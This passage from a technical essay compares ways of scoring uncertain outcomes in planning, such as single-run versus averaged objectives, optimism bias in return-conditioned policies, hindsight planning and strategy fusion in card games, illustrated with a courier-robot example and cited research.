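The order matters when u curves. Suppose u is concave, as when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and write m for E[R]. A concave function never rises above its tangent at m, so u(r) ≤ u(m) + g·(r − m) for every r, where g is the slope at m. Now take the expectation of both sides. The average of R − m is zero, which leaves

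E[u(R)] ≤ u(E[R]).

By Jensen's inequality, the average of u(R) is at most u of the average R when u is concave. For example, if u is the square root and R is 0 or 100 with equal probability, the average of the roots is 5, but the root of the average is about 7.1. The inequality reverses if u is convex.

If the result is a single number and more of it is always better, u(E[R]) ranks policies the same way the plain average does, however u curves. An owner who hates long trips but applies that dislike only to the average time will still send the robot by ferry, because an average of 40 minutes is less than 42.

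### Goods that arrive on different runs

With several goods, the two criteria can rank policies in opposite orders. Roijers and colleagues compare two policies in a small world. The first leads with equal probability to a state that yields 3 units of one good at every step or to a state that yields 3 units of the other. The second always leads to a state that yields 1 unit of each. The score is the product of the two amounts, which might suit food and water, since neither is much use without the other.

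| Policy | Result per step | Average result | Score of the average | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | (3, 0) or (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | 0 |
| Steady | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The gamble provides more of both goods on average, yet it scores zero on every run. When the score is the product of the two amounts, X and Y, the gap between the criteria is their covariance: E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y). The covariance is negative if one good tends to be scarce when the other is plentiful. Here it is −2.25, which exactly cancels E[X]·E[Y].

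If one household follows the policy n times, independently, and stores what it receives, its score is the product of its average amounts per run. The gamble's expected score is then 2.25·(1 − 1/n), which is 0 for one run, 1.125 for two and 2.025 for ten, so the gamble beats the steady policy from two runs onward. Roijers and colleagues similarly recommend u(E[R]) when the same user will run a policy many times and the results accumulate, and E[u(R)] when the runs are few or each serves a different user.

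Patients are separate users in this sense. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy used clinical trial data to plan drug treatments that balance relief against side effects. A policy could give one patient full relief with severe side effects, and the next no relief and no side effects. The average would look like a fair compromise that neither patient received. Each patient has one course of treatment, so Roijers and colleagues conclude that E[u(R)] is the right criterion. The hospital's drug spending accumulates over patients, though, so the hospital might reasonably judge cost by the average and health by each patient's outcome.

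### Exploration and imitation

The same choice arises for objectives about how often an agent visits each state. For example, an explorer should spread its time evenly across states, and an imitator should match a demonstrator's visit frequencies. Let d list the share of time the agent spends in each state during one run, and let f(d) be a score, where lower is better. The single-trial objective is E[f(d)]. The infinite-trials objective is f(E[d]), because the pooled frequencies of infinitely many runs equal the expected frequencies.

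Suppose a robot must enter one of two rooms, and the door then locks permanently behind it. We want it to divide its time evenly between the rooms, so we define the cost as the sum of the squared shares of time, which is ½ for an even split and 1 for a run spent in one room. If the robot picks a room by tossing a coin, its expected share is ½ for each room, so f(E[d]) is ½, the lowest possible cost. But the robot spends every actual run in one room, so the cost of each run is 1. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) uses a similar example to prove that the two objectives can differ even when runs last forever.

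They also prove that the gap shrinks with the number of runs. If the cost applies to the pooled frequencies of K independent runs, and f is strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, measured by a constant c), then the gap is at least

(c / 2K) · Σ Var(d(s, a)),

summed over all states s and actions a. The variance is that of the agent's visits within one run. For the locked rooms, the pooled cost is exactly ½ + 1/(2K), so ten robots together have an expected cost of 0.55.

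Mutti and colleagues, who had studied runs of fixed length, suggested that the difference fades when runs are infinitely long. Santos and colleagues find that this is true only if the agent always ends up moving among the same set of states, whatever fixed policy it follows, and the objective concerns long-run shares of time. The shares in almost every run then converge to the expected ones, which is the ergodic property that the coin gambler's wealth lacked. When they added a small chance of moving from any state to any other, so that no state could trap the agent, the difference disappeared for long-run shares.

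Discounting later visits did not close the gap. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first seven steps carry more than half of the total weight, so even an endless run is effectively short. Similarly, if a door opens once in a thousand steps on average, a real robot that works for a hundred steps will usually stay in one room, whatever would happen over an endless run.

Matching the frequencies within each run may not always be the right goal for an imitator. For example, a demonstrator might pick one of two rooms at random each morning and stay there all day. Over many days, the demonstrator averages half the time in each room. A robot that walks back and forth between the rooms, spending half of every day in each, gets a perfect single-trial score, while the demonstrator's own days score badly. If the designer wants the robot to behave like the demonstrator, the robot needs to match the distribution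 of whole histories, which neither objective requires.

### What the agent has to remember

For discounted visits, f(E[d]) never requires memory, because every policy has the same expected visit frequencies as some policy that reacts only to the current state. With E[f(d)], memory can help. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* proves this with an example that can be pictured as a robot moving between two rooms and a hall. The robot starts in one of the rooms at random and returns to the hall after every visit, where it chooses which room to enter next. Its goal is to divide its time evenly between the rooms.

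The hall looks the same wherever the robot started. If the robot remembers its starting room, it can enter the other one and alternate from then on. If it knows only the time, it can follow a timetable such as "room 2, room 1, room 2", but half the time the first room on the timetable is the one it started in. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot that remembers spends 55 percent of its discounted room time in one room and 45 percent in the other. The robot with the timetable gets the same split if it starts in room 1, but 64 to 36 if it starts in room 2. A robot that reacts only to the hall does worse still, because it must use the same odds on every visit.

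Roijers and colleagues give an example with two goods, where the score is the smaller of the two totals. An agent arrives at its last choice with (5, 0) or (3, 3), and it can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it has (5, 0), it should add (0, 5), for a score of 5. If it has (3, 3), it should add (4, 4), for a score of 7. If the two histories are equally likely, its expected score is 6, while an agent that always adds (4, 4) has an expected score of 5.5. Under u(E[R]), remembering the history doesn't help in this example. An agent that forgets its history and tosses a coin between the two additions has average totals of (6, 6), which also score 6.

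### Planning for one run

Adding a running record of the agent's visits to the state turns the single-trial problem back into an ordinary MDP, just as adding the elapsed time did for the courier's two ferry crossings. At step t, the agent adds γᵗ to the record's entry for its current state and action, where γ is the discount factor. The cost is zero until a final step H, when it equals f applied to the record. Standard planning methods work on this enlarged process, and its best policy never needs to randomise, whereas the best policy for f(E[d]) may have to.

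Stopping at step H gives a policy whose objective value is within 8Lγᴴ of the best possible, where L limits how fast f can change with the frequencies. For an imitation objective with L = 4, a discount factor γ = 0.9 and H = 100 steps, this bound is less than 0.001.

The main obstacle is the number of states. At a discount factor of 0.9, visits at different times add different amounts, so different histories produce different records. With a choice of two actions at each step, 100 steps already produce about 10³⁰ records.

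The researchers prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem: given the numbers 3, 5 and 9, does some selection add up to 10? The answer here is no, since the possible totals are 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17. The agent meets the numbers one at a time, includes or skips each, and tries to minimize the squared distance between its total and 10. A policy can bring that distance to zero exactly when some selection adds up to 10, so finding the best policy answers the question. The difficulty comes from scoring single runs, since the squared distance itself is smooth and convex. An agent that includes each number with probability 10/17 has an expected total of exactly 10, so f(E[d]), which scores the average, gives it a perfect score.

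Approximate methods may still work even though the problem is hard in the worst case. The paper uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plans only from the agent's current situation. Before each real step, the planner simulates many continuations. Each simulation follows branches that have done well so far, adds a new branch, plays on to the end with a simple policy and updates the averages along its path. The agent then takes the action that looks best, and the planner starts again from the new state and record. With enough simulations, this finds the best action.

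The experiments used 4,000 simulations per step and ten runs for each setting. The baselines were a random policy and the best policy for the infinite-trials objective.

| Task and environment | Random policy | Best policy for the average | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even exploration, small test world | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Even exploration, frozen lake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Even exploration, taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
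| Even exploration, mountain car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, small test world | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation, frozen lake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, mountain car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Lowest worst case of three costs, small test world | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

The figures are average costs for single runs, so lower is better. Tree search had the lowest cost in every task except taxi imitation, where it tied. The policy in the middle column was optimal for a different objective and couldn't react to its own past, so the table shows how much a designer loses by solving the averaged problem when single runs count. The loss is large in several settings. However, all the environments are small standard tests. The method also needs a simulator, and its record has an entry for every combination of state and action, which may be impractical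 in a large environment.

### Targets for an expected value

The agent that includes each number with probability 10/17 hits its target on average but misses it on every run. Aspiration-based agents can do the same. Such an agent aims for a target expected value of some quantity, called its aspiration, and does not try to exceed it. This is meant to avoid the extreme actions that maximising can require. An expected target is easy to meet because, if one action has an expected result below the target and another has one above it, some mixture of the two meets it exactly.

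Give the courier an aspiration of 40 minutes, and the ferry fulfils it perfectly, although every trip misses by 20 minutes. With an aspiration of 41 minutes, the robot can toss a coin between the ferry and the bridge. Its trips then take 20, 42 or 60 minutes, while a robot that always took the bridge would fail the aspiration but miss by only one minute each time. For a target a, the average squared miss has two parts:

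E[(R − a)²] = (E[R] − a)² + Var(R).

An aspiration for the expected value makes the first part zero but doesn't limit the second. The coin-tossing courier's average squared miss is 201, compared with 1 for the bridge.

In a task with several steps, the result of a single run depends on how the agent adjusts its target along the way. Suppose a tank should end up with 10 litres of water. A faulty pump first delivers 0 or 10 litres with equal probability, and the agent can then add up to 10 litres with a reliable one. If it always adds 5, the tank ends up with 5 or 15 litres. If it adds whatever is missing, the tank always ends up with 10. Both policies have an expected total of 10, so an aspiration stated only at the start permits either.

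The designer can rule out the bad policy by having the agent subtract what is already in the tank from its target before each step. This requires a record of the past, and it works only while the agent can still reach the remaining target. If the faulty pump sometimes delivered 20 litres and the agent could not drain the tank, the agent could not bring those runs back to 10 litres.

### One step, one run or many

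A designer can also apply u to each step before summing, so that a run scores Σ u(Rₜ). Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a car that hits obstacles. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of each impact, and many light bumps do not amount to one hard crash. They argue that the choice between scoring steps, runs and averages depends on how long a harm takes to develop, and that one problem can contain several such harms. In radiotherapy, for instance, each session should spare the healthy organs, but the total dose has to kill the tumour.

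In their main example, a company assigns three employees with different skill levels to three toxic tasks every day for a month. The table gives the daily doses from their model, before they add random variation.

| Employee | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most skilled | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Middle | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Least skilled | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The score for each employee falls steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and around 400 in a month. If each employee always does the task that matches their skill, nobody exceeds 25 in a day, but the most skilled employee receives 525 in 30 days. To bring that total below 400, someone else must do task 1 on some days, but both of the others then exceed the daily limit. No schedule satisfies both limits, and a designer who specifies only one will not notice the conflict.

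The policy trained on daily scores learned the fixed assignment, and the one trained on monthly scores learned a rotation that kept everyone near 400 but sometimes broke the daily limit. The policy trained on the score of the expected monthly dose protected the two more skilled employees and left the third with heavy exposure. A policy trained on the product of all three scores showed this pattern even more strongly. The score function helps explain this result because it flattens out at high doses, so further exposure barely lowers the score once an employee is far above the limit. Mertens and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. They used only three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so the algorithms may account for some of the differences.

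They assign chronic exposure, which builds up over months or years, to u(E[R]). But an employee has only one career, so their total dose is the result of a single long run. If exposure varies independently from month to month, the employee's monthly average will be close to the expected value, and the two criteria nearly agree. If the company tosses a coin once to decide which of two equally skilled employees will handle the most toxic substance from then on, both have the same expected dose, but one of them gets all the exposure.

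## What goes wrong when a planner acts as if it knew which future was coming?

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines the Outcome Pump, a device that makes a chosen outcome happen by resetting time whenever that outcome doesn't occur. Someone who sets it to "heads" and tosses a coin will see heads. The user can also set a different probability of a reset for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99 percent of the time and tails 1 percent, the odds move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

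If outcome x normally has probability P(x) and triggers a reset with probability r(x), the pump makes the probability of x proportional to P(x) · (1 − r(x)). The same formula gives the probability of x given that no reset occurs. Anyone with a model of the world can therefore calculate what the pump would produce, but the calculation alone doesn't make the outcome happen.

The essay is about how hard it is to state a wish. The pump's user asks for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and an explosion hurls her body into the air. Yudkowsky adds in a 2024 note that the example is about the complexity of human values and not literally about an AI. The pump is a useful contrast for the theory of planning because it controls luck. If the courier robot had a pump set to "this trip takes 20 minutes", it could board the ferry and be sure of a fast crossing. Without the pump,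 the robot controls only whether it boards, and half of its ferry trips take 60 minutes.

A planner can overlook this difference in two ways. It can assume that the future will be a good one and pick the action that usually comes before such a future. Or it can consider every possible future, but plan for each as if it would know which one it was in.

### Policies that copy successful runs

Some learning programs, such as Decision Transformer (2021), train on records of past runs, each labelled with its return, which is the run's total reward. They learn to predict the next action from the current state and the return, without estimating what each action is worth. The user then asks for a high return, and the program takes the actions that usually came before such a return.

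The method makes sense in a world without chance, where a sequence of actions that once earned a return of 100 will earn it again. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* that when outcomes depend on chance, the method can fail however much data the program has. In their simplest task, an agent chooses between an action that always gives a reward of 1 and two gambles. One gamble gives a reward of 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the other averages −5. The data come from an agent that chose each action equally often.

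Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. The safe action always produces this return and the first gamble produces it half the time, so two thirds of the runs with a return of 1 used the safe action and one third used the gamble. A policy that copies these runs earns, on average,

⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

More data would only bring the copied proportions closer to two thirds and one third. The copied runs never include those in which the same gamble lost, because those runs have a different label.

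The result also depends on what the agents in the records happened to do. By Bayes' rule, the proportion of an action among successful runs is

P(action | success) = P(success | action) · P(action) / P(success),

where P(action) is how often the action occurs in the records. Suppose the courier has to arrive within 45 minutes, which the bridge always allows and the ferry allows half the time. If half of the recorded trips used each route, a robot that copies the successful ones takes the bridge two thirds of the time. If 90 percent of the recorded trips used the ferry, the robot takes the bridge only 18 percent of the time. It is then on time in 59 percent of its trips, hardly better than the 55 percent in the records.

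For this deadline, the robot could improve by collecting new records with its new policy and training again. Each round doubles the odds that it takes the bridge rather than the ferry, because a bridge trip is twice as likely to be on time. After seven rounds, the robot would take the bridge about 93 percent of the time. But programs like Decision Transformer typically learn from a fixed set of records. More rounds also would not help a robot asked for a 20-minute trip, since only the ferry ever takes 20 minutes.

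### Which goals such a policy can reach

Paster and colleagues worked out exactly when copying succeeds. They call a goal consistently achievable if the policy trained on it meets the goal with probability 1. They assume that the policy perfectly reproduces the proportions in the records and that some recorded runs met the goal. Under these assumptions, a goal is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step, knowing that the run will meet the goal does not change the probabilities of the next state, given the earlier states and actions.

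The reason becomes clear when the probability of a history h is written as a product over its steps. Among the recorded runs that met goal z, it is

Pr(h | z) = Π P(action | past, z) · P(next state | past, action, z).

When the trained policy acts in the world, it is

Pr(h | policy) = Π P(action | past, z) · P(next state | past, action).

The action terms are identical because the policy copies them. If the goal is independent of luck, the state terms are identical too. The policy then produces the same histories as the successful runs, so it always meets the goal too. In the gambling task, the state terms differ. The first gamble always wins in runs with a return of 1, but it wins only half the time when the policy tries it.

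Conversely, if the policy always meets the goal, selecting the runs that met it removes nothing, so the selection can't change the probabilities of the next states. The published theorem refers to the whole past because Mengjiao Yang and co-authors found a counterexample to an earlier version, which considered only the latest state and action. The corrected guarantee requires a policy with memory.

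The theorem limits only this way of training, and other planners can reach goals that the theorem excludes. For example, the courier can be certain to arrive within 45 minutes by taking the bridge. But "arrive within 45 minutes" fails the theorem's condition if the records include ferry trips, because those trips met the deadline by luck. The objective is still sound, and a planner that compared the probability of success on each route would choose correctly.

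### Replacing the return with an average

The remedy of Paster and colleagues, called ESPER, changes the labels on the records. It has three stages:

1. A neural network sorts the recorded runs into clusters. It tries to make the cluster useful for predicting the agent's actions but useless for predicting what the world does next. A second network tries to predict the next state with the help of the cluster, and the first learns to defeat it.
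2. The program calculates the average return of the runs in each cluster.
3. It trains a policy to predict actions from the current state and this average.

In the gambling task, a suitable sorting groups the runs by action. The winning and losing runs of the first gamble are then both labeled −2.5, and only runs of the safe action are labeled 1, so a policy asked for 1 takes the safe action.

One can do the same with a history-level objective. For the 45-minute deadline, bridge trips average a score of 1 and ferry trips average ½, so a robot asked for a score of 1 takes the bridge. A request for a guaranteed 20-minute trip would match no cluster, since no route averages 20 minutes.

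The 2022 experiments compared three methods on tasks where the best possible average score is 1. Conservative Q-learning, the method in the middle column, estimates the value of each action and is designed to keep those estimates low.

| Task | Asking for a return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

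In Connect Four, players drop pieces into columns and try to get four in a row. The opponent played perfectly except that it failed to block the rightmost column 20 percent of the time. Half of the recorded games came from a nearly perfect player and half from one who always used the rightmost column, hoping the opponent wouldn't block it. Both kinds of player sometimes won, so a program that copies winners can't tell them apart by their results. It is unclear how badly the program failed, because its score is 0.8 in the paper's table, but according to the text it could not exceed 0.2, a win rate of 60 percent. The same method with a simpler network scored 0.24.

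2048 is a puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after each move. The researchers simplified it so that a player wins by making a 128 tile. Twenty times as much data did not improve the program conditioned on a target return, but it brought ESPER's results closer to what the user requested.

These tests were small, with three random seeds each. ESPER also needs a fairly good model of the world, and its first stage can be sensitive to the training settings. On standard robot-movement tasks, which involve almost no randomness, it performed about as well as Decision Transformer. Most earlier tests used tasks like these, which helps explain why the problem attracted little attention.

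### Searching for a lucky trajectory

A program can make the same mistake when it searches through futures it has generated. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) discusses Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states, actions and rewards as one sequence, much as a language model predicts words. To plan, it extends several candidate sequences step by step and keeps those with the highest estimated return, so the search selects the world's responses as well as the agent's actions.

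In their example, one action leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and another leads to 6 or 4, also with equal probability. The second action has a higher average reward (5 rather than 0) and a better worst case. But the highest-scoring sequence contains the first action followed by a reward of 10, so the program picks the first action. This error can occur even if the program's model of the probabilities is perfect, because it comes from how the program searches. Decision Transformer makes the same choice if the user asks for the highest return in the records, because only the first action yields 10.

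Asking Decision Transformer for a return of 6 would produce the right action here. In a less familiar environment, though, the user may not know which returns are realistic. Too high a target encourages reckless behaviour, and a lower one can make the agent miss opportunities when circumstances are good.

Villaflor and colleagues therefore train one model for the agent's behaviour and another for the world's responses. In their driving simulator, a behaviour might be following the car ahead closely or keeping a distance, and a response might be an oncoming car going straight or turning. The planner tries each behaviour against each response and picks the behaviour with the best worst case. It assumes that each behaviour and response stays fixed over the planning period, so computation grows linearly with the length of that period instead of exponentially. They report that the method outperformed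 earlier ones on several simulated driving tasks.

In this remedy, separating actions from responses removes the bias towards lucky futures, and choosing by the worst case adds caution. The courier would now take the bridge, even though the ferry has the lower average. A designer who wants the best average can keep the separate models and weight each response by its probability.

Diffusion planners can make the same error. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it gradually until a plausible trajectory remains, and a planner can steer this process towards trajectories with high scores. If the steering can alter the states as well as the actions, it can turn a slow ferry into a fast one in the plan. The designer can avoid this by steering only the actions and letting an unsteered world model predict the states.

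### Planning as probabilistic inference

The bias can also affect a planner with an exact model of the world. Planning as inference adds an imaginary observation, "this history was a success", and calculates which actions are probable given that observation. Its appeal is that the planner can then use existing algorithms for probabilistic inference. The chance that a history counts as a success is proportional to exp(V(h)/α), where V(h) is its score. A smaller α makes success depend more sharply on the score. By Bayes' rule,

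Pr(h | success) ∝ Pr(h) · exp(V(h)/α),

where Pr(h) is the probability of h if the agent chooses its actions by some default policy p. An Outcome Pump would produce this distribution if its chance of not resetting were proportional to exp(V(h)/α).

For a single decision, this calculation makes the probability of action a proportional to p(a) · E[exp(V/α) | a]. Suppose the courier's score is minus the number of minutes, α is 10, and the default policy chooses each route half the time. The bridge has weight exp(−4.2), or about 0.015. The ferry has weight ½ · exp(−2) + ½ · exp(−6), or about 0.069, nearly all of it from the fast crossing. The robot therefore takes the ferry with probability 0.82.

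The calculation treats the ferry as if it would certainly take about 27 minutes. This is the courier's exponential risk measure with a negative β, so the planner seeks risk instead of avoiding it. The planner's beliefs about the ferry also change. Given success and a ferry trip, the probability that the ferry ran fast is 0.98, although nothing the robot does can raise the actual chance of a fast ferry above ½.

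To remove the bias, the designer allows the calculation to change the agent's choices but not the world's probabilities. The planner looks for a distribution q that is as close as possible to Pr(h | success), subject to

q(h) = Π q(action | past) · P(next state | past, action).

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of ln[q(h) / Pr(h | success)]. The world's probabilities appear in both q(h) and Pr(h), so they cancel. What remains is to maximise

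E[V(h)] − α · E[Σ ln(q(action | past) / p(action | past))],

where both averages are taken under q. The first term is the ordinary expected score. The second is a penalty for departing from the default policy.

For the courier's single decision, the probability of choosing a route is now proportional to p(a) · exp(E[V | a]/α). The planner averages the scores before applying the exponential, whereas the biased version applies the exponential first. The table shows how often each version takes the ferry, including when the bridge route is shorter, at 30 minutes.

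| Time by bridge | Biased version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| 42 minutes | 82% | 55% |
| 30 minutes | 58% | 27% |

The penalty for departing from the default policy makes the corrected robot sometimes take the ferry even when the bridge is quicker on average. As α approaches zero, this effect disappears and the robot always takes the route with the lowest average travel time. The biased version, in the same limit, chooses the route with the best possible outcome, so it would take the ferry even if the bridge took 21 minutes. The two versions agree in a world without chance.

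### Planning for each future separately

Deterministic planning problems are much easier to solve than probabilistic ones, so researchers have looked for ways to turn probabilistic problems into deterministic ones. FF-Replan, an early planner, solved a single deterministic version of the problem, followed that plan until something unexpected happened, and then planned again. This was fast, but it ignored the uncertainty. For example, if the ferry is always fast in the deterministic version, the robot boards it whenever the bridge takes more than 20 minutes.

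Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, use many futures instead of one. For each action that the agent could take now, the planner proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a set of possible futures at random. In each future, the result of every chance event is fixed in advance.
2. For each future, a deterministic planner finds the best plan that starts with the action.
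3. The planner averages the costs of these plans.

The agent takes the action with the lowest average cost and repeats the calculation from its new situation. The planner outperformed several probabilistic planners, including FF-Replan, on many problems. The paper also discusses conditions under which the approach is certain to work and gives examples where it fails. *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning*, a later paper by Yoon, Ruml and colleagues, describes the method as surprisingly successful but very computationally demanding.

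This can fail if the courier robot has two more options at the depot and no board at the quay shows which boat is running. The robot can spend 3 minutes phoning the ferry company to find out whether the ferry is fast or slow today. If the ferry is fast, the whole trip takes 23 minutes. If it is slow, the robot drives over the bridge and the trip takes 45 minutes. The average is 34 minutes.

The robot can also walk for 1 minute along a one-way path to a junction, from which it can still reach either the ferry or the bridge in the usual time. It learns nothing on the way and can't phone from the junction. The next table gives the cost of the best plan in each future, the average of these costs, and the average the robot can actually achieve.

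| First action | Ferry runs fast | Ferry runs slow | Hindsight value | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive over the bridge | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Board the ferry | 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Phone the company | 23 | 45 | 34 | 34 |
| Walk to the junction | 21 | 43 | **32** | **41** |

The planner calculates that the robot will take the ferry from the junction on fast days and the bridge on slow days, so it values the junction at 32 minutes and sends the robot there. At the junction, the robot still doesn't know which kind of day it is. It recalculates, finds 40 minutes for the ferry and 42 for the bridge, and takes the ferry. Its trips average 41 minutes, 7 more than if it had phoned and 1 more than if it had boarded the ferry at once.

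Sampling more futures doesn't help, because the table already uses the exact probabilities. The error comes from the order of two operations. Write c(a, π, w) for the cost in future w if the agent takes action a and then follows policy π. The hindsight value of a is E[min c(a, π, w)], where the planner chooses a separate π for every w. The true value is min E[c(a, π, w)], where the agent has to choose one π for all of them. In each future, the best plan for that future costs no more than any other plan, so

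E[min c(a, π, w)] ≤ min E[c(a, π, w)].

The hindsight value can therefore be too low but never too high. Decision theorists call the gap the expected value of perfect information. At the junction it is 40 − 31 = 9 minutes, the average time the robot would save if someone told it which ferry was running.

This also explains why a hindsight planner undervalues gathering information. It assumes the robot will know the day's ferry even without calling, so the call seems to waste three minutes. With a one-minute walk available, the planner would choose the call only if it took less than a minute.

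A two-way path would be worse. At the junction, the planner would estimate 1 + 31 = 32 minutes for walking back to the depot, less than the 40 for taking the ferry. At the depot, walking to the junction would again look best. The robot would walk back and forth without ever delivering the parcel, always expecting to arrive in about half an hour.

### Strategy fusion in card games

Researchers studied this error in the card game bridge long before the 2008 paper. Bridge players can't see all the cards, so many programs draw random layouts of the hidden cards that fit the evidence so far. They solve each layout as if every card were face up, then play the card with the best average result.

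Suppose a player needs one more trick and must guess which opponent holds a missing queen. In every layout the program considers, the queen's location is known, so it rates any play that postpones the guess as a certain win. It could therefore choose such a play over one that wins 80 percent of the time, even though in the real game it has to guess and may be wrong half the time. This error is called strategy fusion, because the program combines strategies for different layouts into one that no player could follow.

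Frank and Basin (1996) argue in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* that even a large sample of layouts would not solve the problem. They use a formal model of the game to show why such programs must play less than optimally, and they trace the failure to two separate causes, strategy fusion and non-locality. Non-locality means that the value of a position can depend on parts of the game outside it. An opponent who knows more than the player can steer towards some positions and away from others, so reaching a position is evidence about the hidden cards.

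*Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) measured the loss on a large set of bridge problems from an expert book. Random sampling solved 66 percent of them, while the paper's new method, payoff-reduction minimaxing, solved over 95 percent and was accurate enough to reveal five errors in the book.

Strategy fusion can also make a planner too pessimistic when it credits an opponent with knowledge the opponent lacks. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player may either leave and lose 0.6 or play for a stake of 1. The second player can't see the first player's move. If both choose at random, playing is worth 0 on average, so the first player should play. But a planner that solves the game separately for each first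 move lets the second player answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. It leaves because it concludes that playing always loses 1.

### The same observations, the same action

The fix is to require that if two histories h and h′ look the same to the agent up to some moment, its policy chooses the same action at that moment, so π(h) = π(h′). Arjonilla and colleagues define strategy fusion as a violation of this condition. A scenario tree automatically meets this condition because it branches only when the agent learns something.

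The courier's planner can list each strategy's result in both futures and take averages only once the list is complete. From the junction, the ferry takes 21 minutes on a fast day and 61 on a slow one, and the bridge takes 43 on both, so the averages are 41 and 43. The list has no strategy that takes 21 minutes on a fast day and 43 on a slow one, because the robot can't tell the two days apart at the junction. After a phone call it can, so the list includes a strategy that takes 23 minutes on a fast day and 45 on a slow one. That strategy has the lowest average, 34 minutes, so the planner now phones.

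Enforcing the condition throughout a long problem takes a lot of computation. Suppose the agent makes ten decisions with two options each. A hindsight planner with 100 sampled futures solves 100 separate problems, each with only 1,024 possible plans. But if the agent receives one of two signals between decisions, it may have to choose in any of 1,023 different situations, which gives about 10³⁰⁸ policies. A planner can work backwards through the tree of situations instead of listing every policy, but it still has to keep track of what the agent would know at each point.

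Arjonilla and colleagues therefore enforce the condition only for the first few moves and solve each future separately after that. They prove that looking one move further ahead never increases the number of situations with strategy fusion. In a game of limited length, the number reaches zero if the method looks ahead to the end of the game. The courier needs to look only two moves ahead, since the problem is the choice at the junction.

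They tested their method against a standard program that solves every future separately after the first move. The standard program had one second to think. In a small version of Dark Chess, where players see only the enemy pieces they can capture, their method had 100 seconds. It won about 45 percent of games when it enforced the condition for one move, 65 percent for two and 80 percent for three. In Battleship and a simple card game, where both players can see most of what happens, enforcing the condition for more moves made no difference.

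Reducing strategy fusion didn't always improve play. Against another opponent in Dark Chess, the two-move version did worse than the one-move version. The reason for the gains is also not entirely clear. To save time, the main experiments finished each sampled game with random moves instead of solving it. Random moves make no use of hidden information, so some of the improvement may come from searching further ahead.

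Hindsight planning is still useful when its assumption does little harm. Its values are exact if the agent will learn what it needs before its next decision. If a sign at the junction showed which boat was running, the true average would be 32 minutes. The values are also exact if one plan is best in every future. If the courier only has to arrive within 45 minutes, driving over the bridge from the junction meets the deadline on both kinds of day, so the robot doesn't need to know which kind it is.

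Inexact values do no harm if the best action still ranks first. If the walk to the junction took ten minutes, the planner would value going there at 41 minutes instead of the true 50, and would still phone. The danger is greatest when an agent can put off a decision with little loss but learns nothing by waiting, or when it has to give something up to get information it will need later.

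## If only one future will happen, what does the agent choose between?

Suppose the ferry company draws lots at noon to decide which boat sails, with a 60 percent chance of the fast one. In the morning, the courier robot doesn't know whether its crossing will take 20 or 60 minutes. Philosophers disagree about whether there is already a fact about which boat will sail. If there isn't, it is unclear what the robot's probabilities measure. The robot's own action raises a similar puzzle. If its program is certain to send it to the ferry, the trip over the bridge won't happen, yet the program has to evaluate that trip to reject it.

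### The sea battle

Aristotle discusses an argument that nobody can affect the future. Suppose it is true today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Then it was already true yesterday. Nobody can change the past, so nobody can now make that truth false, and the battle is unavoidable. The same reasoning applies if it is true today that there will be no battle. Either way, Aristotle observes, deliberating would be pointless.

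One reply is that truth doesn't imply necessity. "If there will be a battle, there will be a battle" is necessarily true, but this doesn't make the battle necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Future Contingents* gives an example from Richard Sorabji. Even if it has always been true that a man is going to swim, he can still stay out of the water, and if he did, it would always have been false that he was going to swim.

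Most scholars think Aristotle replied differently, by denying that the claim about the battle is true or false yet. On this reading, he gives up bivalence, the principle that every claim is either true or false. He still keeps the law of excluded middle, so it is true that there either will or won't be a battle.

### One marked branch, or none

If the past leaves several futures open, the possible histories form a branching tree. On the view that the logician Arthur Prior called Ockhamist, "it will rain" is true at a moment in a history if it rains later in that history. But a prediction made today belongs to many histories and may come true in only some of them. An Ockhamist can still call it simply true or false by adding that one of these histories is actual.

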